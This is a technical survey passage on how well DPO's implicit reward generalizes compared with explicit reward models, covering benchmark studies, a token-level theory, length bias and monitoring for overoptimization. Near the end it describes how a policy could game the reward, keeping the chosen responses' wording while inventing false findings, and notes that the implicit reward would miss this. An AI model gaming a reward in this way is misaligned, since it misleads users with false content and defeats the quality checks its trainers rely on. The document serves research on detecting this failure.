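As a policy moves away from its reference model, its responses look less and less like those in the preference dataset. Anyone using the implicit reward to score them needs to know how accurate it is on unfamiliar text. Some pairs are difficult for any scorer, which makes an accuracy figure hard to interpret alone, so researchers compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same data.

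### How the comparison works

The researchers train two copies of one language model on the same preference pairs, one with DPO and the other as an explicit reward model. They then compare the accuracy of the two rewards on preference pairs that neither copy has seen, where random guessing would be 50% accurate.

Held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs measure in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution pairs can differ from the training pairs in their prompts, the source of their responses, or their wording. For example, if the training pairs contain one model's answers to cooking questions, the test pairs could contain the same model's answers to tax questions, a different model's answers to the cooking questions, or the original answers reworded.

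In a typical DPO run, the prompts stay the same while the policy's responses gradually change, so testing the implicit reward on responses from a new source is the closest match to overoptimization. The match is inexact because the test responses usually come from another model rather than from the policy that supplies the reward.

### Five unfamiliar datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used six preference datasets. People labelled four: HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant), Arena (conversations in which users compared two chatbots), WebGPT (answers written with the help of web browsing) and a set of summaries. GPT-4 labelled the other two, UltraFeedback and Nectar, which cover general instructions and chat.

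Lin and colleagues trained each model on HH-RLHF, Arena or UltraFeedback and tested it on the other five datasets. They started from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B and used three random seeds for each. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Training set | Explicit, same source | Implicit, same source | Explicit, other five | Implicit, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
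| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
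| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On pairs from the training source, the implicit and explicit rewards both averaged 77% accuracy across the nine rows, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of them. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy out of distribution was 3% lower on average than the explicit model's, and at most 7% lower.

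That shortfall is small compared with the accuracy both kinds of reward lost when moved to the other datasets. Accuracy fell by an average of about 10 percentage points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit rewards.

In-distribution accuracy did not predict which reward would do better on other datasets. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward model on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, but 2.0 points less accurate on the other datasets.

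Results on individual datasets were less one-sided than one might expect from the 90% figure. With Gemma-2B, the explicit model was ahead in 11 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. Its biggest lead was 5 points, when both models were trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar. When they were trained on Arena, the implicit reward was about 1 point ahead on both Nectar and UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues note that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, and that the implicit reward lost much more ground where both prompts and responses differed a lot from the training data.

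The training settings were chosen by in-distribution accuracy on UltraFeedback and then used in every test. For DPO, these were two epochs and a beta of 0.03. Other settings might have produced an implicit reward that generalized better but was less accurate on familiar pairs.

### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

Switching datasets changes the prompts, the writers and often the annotators at once. Lin and colleagues ran two smaller experiments with Gemma-2B to separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new writers.

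To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, both labelled by the same group of annotators. To change the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers to its validation prompts. One was the standard instruction-tuned model, and the other had also gone through iterative DPO, in which a model trains repeatedly on fresh pairs of its own responses. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's procedure. The implicit reward was consistently less accurate than the explicit reward model in both experiments.

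The second experiment is more relevant to overoptimization because its prompts came from the same source as the training data and one of the two sources of responses was a preference-trained model. However, it didn't include responses from a policy that training had damaged, and accuracy on those could be even lower.

### Reworded responses and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues made a finer comparison in their 2025 paper on implicit reward models. They used six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and again ran three seeds for each, for a total of 18 comparisons per test set. The training data were either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems.

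To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the UltraFeedback test responses using as few of the original words as possible, and also translate them into French and Spanish. The original labels remain valid only if the meaning is unchanged. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had changed the meaning, and a second model flagged 9 of all 400 as doubtful. To test a change of subject, they used math and code pairs.

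| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is less robust than an explicit reward model to "token-level" shifts, where the words change but the meaning or subject stays similar. They attribute this to the implicit reward depending more on the specific tokens in a response.

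The most striking evidence comes from RewardMATH, where the implicit reward was right on 97% of held-out pairs. On math problems from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, it did little better than chance, while the explicit model was almost perfect. However, the RewardBench pairs had new problems and writers as well as new wording, with human solutions paired against flawed ones from a language model.

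The UltraFeedback numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Under rewording and translation, the explicit model fell 8.7 points and the implicit reward only 4.4. The implicit reward ended lower because it started lower, at 0.646 against 0.752. Razin and colleagues' answer is that the in-distribution test is already a mild token-level shift, because held-out responses from the same source resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. On the English paraphrases alone, the two rewards fell by about the same amount, the explicit model to 0.687 and the implicit reward to 0.579.

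On math and code, the implicit reward was ahead after training on UltraFeedback. The lead came from two of the three test sets:

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench math | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |

Razin and colleagues leave explaining this lead to future work. In the RewardBench math pairs, the correct solution is always human-written, so a scorer could do well by distinguishing human writing from a model's, without checking the math. This shortcut can't explain the lead on code, where the two programs often differ by only a token or two.

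After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model both did no better than guessing on general chat. They scored slightly below 50% on the UltraFeedback test pairs and on every reworded version of them.

Razin and colleagues also tried a different kind of explicit reward model. They prompted a language model to judge whether an answer is correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Trained on UltraFeedback, this model scored 0.714 in distribution, 0.666 on reworded or translated responses and 0.616 on math and code. These results are close to the standard explicit model's, so the advantage on reworded text doesn't depend on a linear head.

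### Where the two studies disagree

Lin and colleagues use "out of distribution" to mean another preference dataset, usually one that still consists of chat, general instructions or summaries. Razin and colleagues test new wording and new subjects separately, and find that the explicit reward model does better on new wording and the implicit reward does better on new subjects. Lin and colleagues' main test included no dataset devoted to math or code, so it was unlikely to detect the implicit reward's advantage on those subjects.

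Both studies tested on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of math and code. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B models on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on this part and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. In the later study, the explicit model scored 63% and the implicit reward 78%, if math and code are given equal weight as in RewardBench. The ranking reversed even though both studies took their training data from UltraFeedback and their test pairs from RewardBench.

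The amount of training data may explain the difference between the studies. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs or more, and the explicit model saw each pair once. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five passes, until both rewards ranked more than 99% of them correctly. The explicit model's score differs most between the studies, as it would if that model needed many pairs to generalize to new subjects. Two other results from Lin and colleagues fit this explanation. After training on Arena, which has only 22,000 pairs, the implicit reward led on reasoning by 73.6% to 62.0%. After training on the 115,000 pairs of HH-RLHF, the explicit model led by 70.3% to 65.0%. But these datasets differ in much more than size, and neither study varied size alone.

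The studies also differ on familiar pairs. Lin and colleagues found a tie, whereas in the later study the explicit model won all 18 comparisons on UltraFeedback. Part of the difference comes from the choice of dataset. On UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues also found the explicit model ahead with both Gemma models, by 2.7 and 2.6 points, and level with the implicit reward on Mistral. The implicit reward's results on Arena and HH-RLHF offset this lead.

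A policy that overoptimizes during DPO usually answers the same kinds of prompts in a new way, so the tests with new writers and new wording are the relevant ones. The explicit model did better on them in both studies. For a run on math or code, it's unclear from the evidence which reward would rank the policy's new responses better.

### DPO-trained models on public benchmarks

Anyone can score responses with a published DPO model if its reference model is also available. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated more than 80 reward models, including many DPO models. The benchmark's chat section mostly pairs a strong answer with a clearly weaker one. Tulu 2 DPO 70B scored 97.5% on that section, about as well as the best explicit models, but 52.8% on test sets from four older preference datasets. Most other DPO models in the published rankings scored between 48% and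 56% on those test sets, and three Qwen chat models scored below 44%. The top explicit models scored between 71% and 75%.

This comparison doesn't control for training data. Some explicit models had trained on other pairs from the same older datasets, which would have helped them. The Starling reward models had not, and the largest still scored 71.4%. Size helped the DPO models only a little, with Tulu 2's score on the older datasets rising from 47.7% at 7 billion parameters to 52.8% at 70 billion.

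Lambert and colleagues add that annotator disagreement limits accuracy on some older preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, to between 60% and 70%. Lin and colleagues' out-of-distribution scores, in the mid-60s, may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than they appear.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence for the other side, because it compares explicit reward models and DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 family that were trained on the same four preference datasets. It measures their accuracy, in percent, on pairs in which the wrong response is hard to spot. In most pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and one contains a mistake. The benchmark also varies length and formatting, so the wrong response is sometimes the longer and better formatted of the two.

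| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Policy's probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward scored 2 to 5 points higher than the explicit reward model on all four datasets. This fits the lead that Razin and colleagues found for it on math and code, since the benchmark covers those two subjects along with chat and safety. But Liu and colleagues report only overall averages for this comparison, so the higher scores could also come from chat or safety.

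The last column is the policy's ranking accuracy, which leaves out the reference model. It was 6 to 14 points below the implicit reward's accuracy, and on two datasets it was worse than guessing. Leaving out the reference model therefore makes a DPO model much worse at scoring responses.

More recent tests of how wording affects published reward models have mixed results. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the style or wording of responses in chat pairs from *RM-Bench* and checked whether each of 26 reward models became less confident in the correct choice. They defined confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability from the two scores. The DPO model Tulu 2 13B showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the changes. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also trained with DPO, lost confidence under all five changes to the responses, most of all when the researchers added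 headings and lists.

Explicit reward models were also sensitive to wording. Of the 21 in the audit that output a score directly, 17 lost confidence when synonyms replaced key words, and 18 did when the responses were in another language. The audit can't show which type is more sensitive in general, because it includes few DPO models and each model had its own training data.

Explicit reward models are less reliable than some summaries of this literature suggest. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rates their out-of-distribution generalization as "strong", but in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, explicit reward models misranked about a third of unfamiliar pairs. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 current reward models on prompts that express differing preferences, where the best response depends on what the user wants. The most accurate model picked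 the right response from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. An explicit reward model can judge a DPO run better than the implicit reward does and still need checking against people's judgments.

### Labelling new data with the implicit reward

A few points of lost accuracy can have a larger effect once a policy trains on the resulting labels. Lin and colleagues measured this with iterative DPO. They first trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO. In each later round, the current policy wrote eight responses to every prompt in a new set, and a reward scored them. The policy then trained on new pairs, with the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

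One version of the experiment scored responses with a separate explicit reward model. The other used the implicit reward of the policy from the first DPO run, which stayed fixed in later rounds. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark, corrected for response length.

| | Explicit labels | Implicit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.88 | 5.88 |
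| After ordinary DPO | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| After one further round | 13.56 | 11.02 |
| After two further rounds | 13.86 | 11.13 |

Explicit labels improved on ordinary DPO by 3.77 points, and implicit labels by 1.04. The difference may be so large because the procedure picks the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of eight responses, and an extreme score can come from an error in the reward. Errors on unusual responses therefore matter more here than in an accuracy test, which counts every pair equally.

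The implicit labels helped, but the gain was close to the sampling noise. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each comparison were a simple win or loss, a win rate near 11% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Lin and colleagues give no error bars for these win rates, and they tested only one small model.

Implicit labels can work even when the reward is scoring samples from the policy that defines it, as in the first of these rounds. The reward can't be used to evaluate that policy as a whole, but labelling needs only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and those can reflect what the policy learned from the original annotations.

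Using the implicit reward also avoids training a second model. Lin and colleagues needed only about 12 GPU-hours to train a reward model with 2 billion parameters and 36 for one with 7 billion.

Implicit reward gaps also work for selecting training data. A developer can compute the reward margin of every candidate pair and keep those with small margins, which the policy has not yet learned to separate. The labels come from annotators, so a misleading margin adds an unhelpful pair to the training set but doesn't reverse its label. If the candidates come from the same source as the pairs the policy has already trained on, they are the kind of data on which Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward as accurate as an explicit model.

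## Why the implicit reward follows wording rather than meaning

When GPT-4.1 reworded the test responses, the explicit reward model stayed more accurate than the implicit reward, although both had been trained on the same preference pairs. Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how a single training step changes the rewards of responses outside the training data. In an explicit reward model, a step that raises the reward of one response also raises it for responses with a similar meaning. The implicit reward rises mainly for responses that share tokens with the chosen one, and it can fall for a paraphrase.

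### One training step

We want to know how much one small gradient step on a training pair changes the implicit reward of a response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ that isn't in the training data. The training pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

To get a result they could interpret, Razin and colleagues froze the network that produces the hidden vectors. Training then adjusts only the last layer, which is the linear head in an explicit reward model and the token vectors in a language model.

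For the explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, and $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden vector after the network has read prompt $x$ and response $y$. The weight $g$ is $\sigma$ applied to the difference between the rejected and chosen rewards (rejected minus chosen), as in DPO's gradient, and is always positive. The reward of $y'$ therefore rises if its hidden vector lines up better with the chosen response's vector than with the rejected one's. The tokens matter only through these vectors, which are known to encode meaning, so a response's reward can rise even if it shares no words with the chosen response.

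For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \hat r(x',y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2\,\big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}(v)\, \langle a_i, b_j\rangle$$

In $S(v)$, $v$ is one of the two training responses, $i$ runs over the tokens of $y'$, and $j$ runs over the tokens of $v$. The vector $a_i$ is the hidden vector from which the model predicts token $i$ of $y'$, and $b_j$ is the one from which it predicts token $j$ of $v$. The inner products play the same role as before, but each now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

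$$\rho_{ij}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_i = v_j] \;-\; q_j(y'_i) \;-\; p_i(v_j) \;+\; \sum_z p_i(z)\,q_j(z)$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The policy's next-token distribution is $p_i$ at position $i$ of $y'$ and $q_j$ at position $j$ of $v$. The sum runs over every token $z$ in the vocabulary.

The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. A negative coefficient reverses the effect of similar hidden vectors, so resembling the chosen response lowers the reward of $y'$. The CHES score for finding risky pairs sets coefficients of this kind to one, which would hide this effect.

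To illustrate both formulas, suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer on whether the model agrees with a statement, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". For the explicit reward model, let the hidden vectors be (1, 0) after "yes", (−1, 0) after "no", (0.8, 0.5) after "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.5) after "nope", where the first coordinate measures agreement. The table shows how much each answer's reward changes, omitting constant factors.

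| Answer | Role in training | Policy's probability | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | chosen | 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| No | rejected | 0.3 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Certainly | unseen | 0.1 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Nope | unseen | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The constant factors differ between the last two columns, so only signs and orderings are comparable. The explicit reward model correctly raises "certainly" and lowers "nope". The implicit reward lowers both by the same amount, because raising "yes" takes up more probability than lowering "no" frees, and every other word loses the same fraction of its probability. If "no" had started out more likely than "yes", both unseen words would have gained instead.

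### A theorem about unseen answers

In the example, the implicit reward leaves "certainly" and "nope" exactly tied. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general, under the following assumptions:

- The hidden vectors stay frozen during training.
- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- Both kinds of reward are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- The learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge.

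The test pairs consist of single-token responses that never appear as responses in the training set. Both rewards reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at 50% throughout training.

The gradient of the loss is zero for the vectors of tokens that don't appear in any training pair, so those vectors never change. These tokens' log-probabilities change only through the normalization that makes probabilities sum to 1, which shifts all of them equally. Two unseen answers to the same prompt therefore always tie in implicit reward, which counts as half a win.

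The explicit reward model can do better because it scores every response with the same vector, the linear head. Training turns this vector towards the direction that separates the chosen hidden vectors from the rejected ones by the widest margin. With enough training, the model correctly ranks at least the test pairs that this direction ranks correctly. These could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on how well the hidden vectors capture the relevant meaning.

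Real DPO runs violate the first two assumptions. Their hidden vectors change during training, which adds terms to the update that depend on the network's architecture, and their responses are long enough to share many tokens with the training data. The theorem therefore identifies a weakness on new responses but doesn't predict 50% accuracy in practice. Razin and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, the implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the possible responses stay the same.

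### The same answers in other words

To test the prediction without these assumptions, Razin and colleagues trained every weight of four small models: Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". For the paraphrase test, they wrote two new ways of agreeing and two of disagreeing, including "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

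| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

These are averages over the four models and three random seeds. Other learning rates and values of beta gave similar results. The new prompts made almost no difference, while the new wording reversed the implicit reward's ranking of nearly every pair.

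The explicit reward model's success was predictable before training. Razin and colleagues computed the widest-margin direction from the untrained models' hidden vectors. This direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them correctly for the others.

The 2% accuracy is much worse than guessing, which may be due to the particular words used. Both paraphrases that agree begin with "My", and so do two of the four rejected responses in the training set. Training lowers the probability of "My" as the first word, which lowers the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. The disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I", which never opens a training response. If this is the cause, accuracy could have been close to 100% with agreeing paraphrases that began like a chosen response. That would still support the claim that the implicit reward depends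 on wording, but 2% would not be a typical result. On the reworded UltraFeedback responses, which are longer and more varied, the implicit reward's accuracy stayed above chance.

Razin and colleagues also tested two other differences between the rewards, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. The implicit reward uses the hidden vectors at every position in a response, while the explicit reward uses only the last, so they trained an explicit reward model on the average of all the hidden vectors. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained one without a reference model. Neither change removed the gap on reworded responses.

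### The rival explanation: generating is harder than recognizing

Several researchers had proposed a different cause. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. An explicit reward model only has to recognize good answers, whereas the implicit reward belongs to a model that also generates them. If DPO has to learn the harder task, its reward should be less accurate.

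Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, developed this idea to explain why RLHF usually beats DPO. The explicit reward model learns from the same preferences as DPO, and labelling fresh samples with it adds no new human judgments, so in theory RLHF should have no advantage. They prove that the two methods give the same policy if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

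In their experiments, the methods produced different policies. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, first with ordinary DPO and then with *online* DPO, which, like iterative DPO, builds new pairs from the policy's own samples. Here the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and an explicit reward model ranked them. The reward model had started from the same checkpoint as the policy and trained on the same preferences. Online DPO still had a clearly higher win rate than ordinary DPO, even when it started from a policy already trained with ordinary DPO. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

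Swamy and colleagues argue that the explicit reward model is a simple function, which training can find from limited data. Online training then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. DPO's log-ratios must also give every possible next token a value that reflects everything that could follow, whereas an explicit reward model scores only finished responses.

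They also compared three kinds of reward. The explicit reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the log-probability of a policy trained without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit reward. Win rates followed the same order when each reward was used to pick the best of many samples. The difference between the last two suggests that the reference model does some harm, but Razin and colleagues found that removing it didn't change the overall pattern.

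If this argument is right, online training should stop helping when generating is no harder than recognizing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. Computing this score requires the human summary, so a model that can compute it could also copy that summary out. Online DPO brought no improvement on this task.

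Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result also fits the wording-based explanation. ROUGE-L scores exact word matches, so a reward that depends on specific tokens should be at little disadvantage.

A 2025 workshop paper, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, gives two causes besides the difficulty of generating. The first is that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well. The second is that the softmax slows learning by making all the tokens in a large vocabulary compete for probability, even though most of them are rare. The paper proposes removing the softmax and computing the reward from the raw token scores, which made the implicit reward more effective.

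Dropping the softmax would not help in the theorem's setting, though. Without normalization, "certainly" would no longer lose reward when "yes" gains, but its score wouldn't rise either, so it would still tie with "nope". The modified reward would also no longer equal the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities, so it wouldn't be what an ordinary DPO trainer logs.

### Recognizing without generating

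Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even when its policy can't produce them, because the reward measures only the change from the reference model. For example, multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives a policy whose implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one. But this policy's total probability of a correct response is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's.

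With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that factor is 2.7. If the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the new policy does so at most 2.7 times in a billion, yet its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

This construction shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. To test whether it would, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are widely believed to be much harder to generate than to check. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up each of its connections, but no fast general method is known for finding such a route.

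They generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with 10 points and at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Each chosen response listed the points in an order that forms such a cycle, and each rejected response used an order that doesn't. Starting from Pythia-1B, they trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one on these pairs, with three random seeds.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
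| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

To test generation, they sampled one answer from the policy for each of the 1,200 graphs, and none was correct. A success rate above about 0.25% would probably have produced at least one correct cycle. Blind guessing would succeed far less often, because only 20 of the 3.6 million possible orderings are correct for a graph with a single Hamiltonian cycle. Graphs with 8 or 12 points gave similar results.

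This is an extreme case of the problem with held-out accuracy in DPO logs. The implicit reward ranked new pairs almost perfectly, even though the policy never produced a correct answer.

### What remains of the dispute

The experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward must rank answers badly wherever good ones are hard to generate. The graph policy's implicit reward had learned to check routes while the policy's outputs were still useless. The experiment doesn't show that DPO produces policies as good as those from RLHF. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating good answers may explain why DPO's policies are often worse, but they say it doesn't explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy.

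Their reply also doesn't rule out a weaker version of the rival explanation. Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how much data learning requires, and a synthetic task with clear right answers may be easier to learn from than human preferences about summaries. The implicit reward did have lower held-out accuracy in their summarization experiments. But dependence on wording could produce the same result, since even held-out summaries from the same source differ slightly in wording from the training summaries. Neither group ran an experiment that separates the two explanations on natural text.

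Razin and colleagues suggest that dependence on wording could be one reason DPO produces weaker policies. Gopalan and colleagues suggest another, the gap between the true reward and the rewards a policy can express. These causes can all operate in the same run. For monitoring, the cause matters less than whether the implicit reward shows that the policies are worse. On that question, the evidence for dependence on wording is the most direct.

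### Length

Length is another surface feature that the implicit reward can pick up. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues and Reddit summaries. The chosen responses in both datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Lower beta gave longer answers.

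According to Rafailov and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer throughout training, but the win rate stopped improving after a certain point.

Rafailov and colleagues then measured how closely the implicit reward follows length. They sampled responses $y$ from each model on held-out prompts and fitted

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

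where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma$ is the fitted slope and $\epsilon$ is the part that length doesn't explain. They fitted a separate line for each model size and checkpoint and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length explains. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones. At every size, it was also higher under a tighter KL budget. Their hypothesis is that a policy with limited capacity, or limited freedom to move from the reference model, relies more on simple features.

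Part of this relationship would exist without any preference for length. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and on the policy's own samples the expected contribution of each token is never negative. If each token adds 0.02 nats on average, a 40-token summary has an expected log-ratio of 0.8 and an 80-token one has 1.6, whatever they contain. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't prove that training made the policy favor longer responses. But either way, anyone who scores responses with the implicit reward will tend to give longer ones higher scores.

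Park and colleagues proposed a correction that adds a length term to the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{margin} + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a credit of 0.5. This lowers the weight on its gradient from 0.50 to 0.38, so the policy learns less from a preference that length might explain. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

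With the correction, runs at a low beta produced answers about as short as those from uncorrected runs at a beta of 0.5, and had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. The corrected runs had also moved further from the reference model. Length and KL divergence were only weakly related overall, so limiting one doesn't reliably limit the other. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar benefit from a different correction, which shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

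Controlling length does not prevent overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the correction may have made the decline worse. The policy must have been exploiting other features too, so steady answer length doesn't rule out overoptimization.

### What the implicit reward will miss

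If the implicit reward follows wording, it is least likely to reveal a policy that keeps the language of the chosen responses while its content gets worse. Suppose the chosen responses in a dataset often begin "According to the latest research" and then describe real findings. A policy could learn to use the phrase and invent the findings. The shared tokens would keep the implicit reward high even though the findings were false.

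Log-ratios also tend to grow as answers get longer, so padding can look like improvement in the trainer's reward curves. A plot of average response length against training steps would show the added length.

The reward is unpredictable when a policy moves to phrasing that annotators never compared. Two new phrasings with opposite meanings may get similar scores, or which one scores higher may depend on accidental overlap with the training data. This can cause missed problems and false alarms. For example, if only a policy's style changes, the reward's accuracy on pairs written in the new style may fall even though the answers are as good as before.

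The implicit reward can still help choose between answers to the same prompt. Swamy and colleagues sampled several summaries from a DPO policy and kept the one with the highest implicit reward under that policy, which raised the win rate. However, an explicit reward model was significantly better at ranking the samples.

The explicit reward model loses its advantage when the subject changes. It generalizes by using a direction in the space of hidden vectors that separated good responses from bad ones in the training data. If that data was general chat, the direction may have little to do with whether a proof or a program is correct. Razin and colleagues therefore expected no clear winner on new subjects. Their analysis did not predict that the implicit reward would do better on math and code after training on chat.

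For code, part of the reason may be that the two programs in a pair often differ by only a token or two. All the text before the first difference contributes equally to both log-ratios and cancels, so the implicit reward compares only the changed token and what follows it. The explicit reward model has to detect the same small edit in a single vector that summarizes the whole program. Razin and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would not apply to a policy that rewrites its programs from scratch as training continues, because the old and new versions would share little text.

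## Choosing an outside measure of quality

A replacement for the implicit reward must score fresh samples from the current policy, because the damage from overoptimization appears in the policy's outputs. It must also be independent of the policy's probabilities and of the training labels. A scorer trained on the same labels probably has the same errors that DPO trains into the policy.

The routine is similar for every measure. The developer sets aside prompts that don't appear in the training pairs, then generates answers to them from the reference model and each saved checkpoint, using the same sampling settings. The scorer must not change between checkpoints, or their scores won't be comparable.

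### How many samples it takes

Suppose a judge compares a checkpoint's answers with the reference model's on $n$ prompts. If the true win rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured one is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

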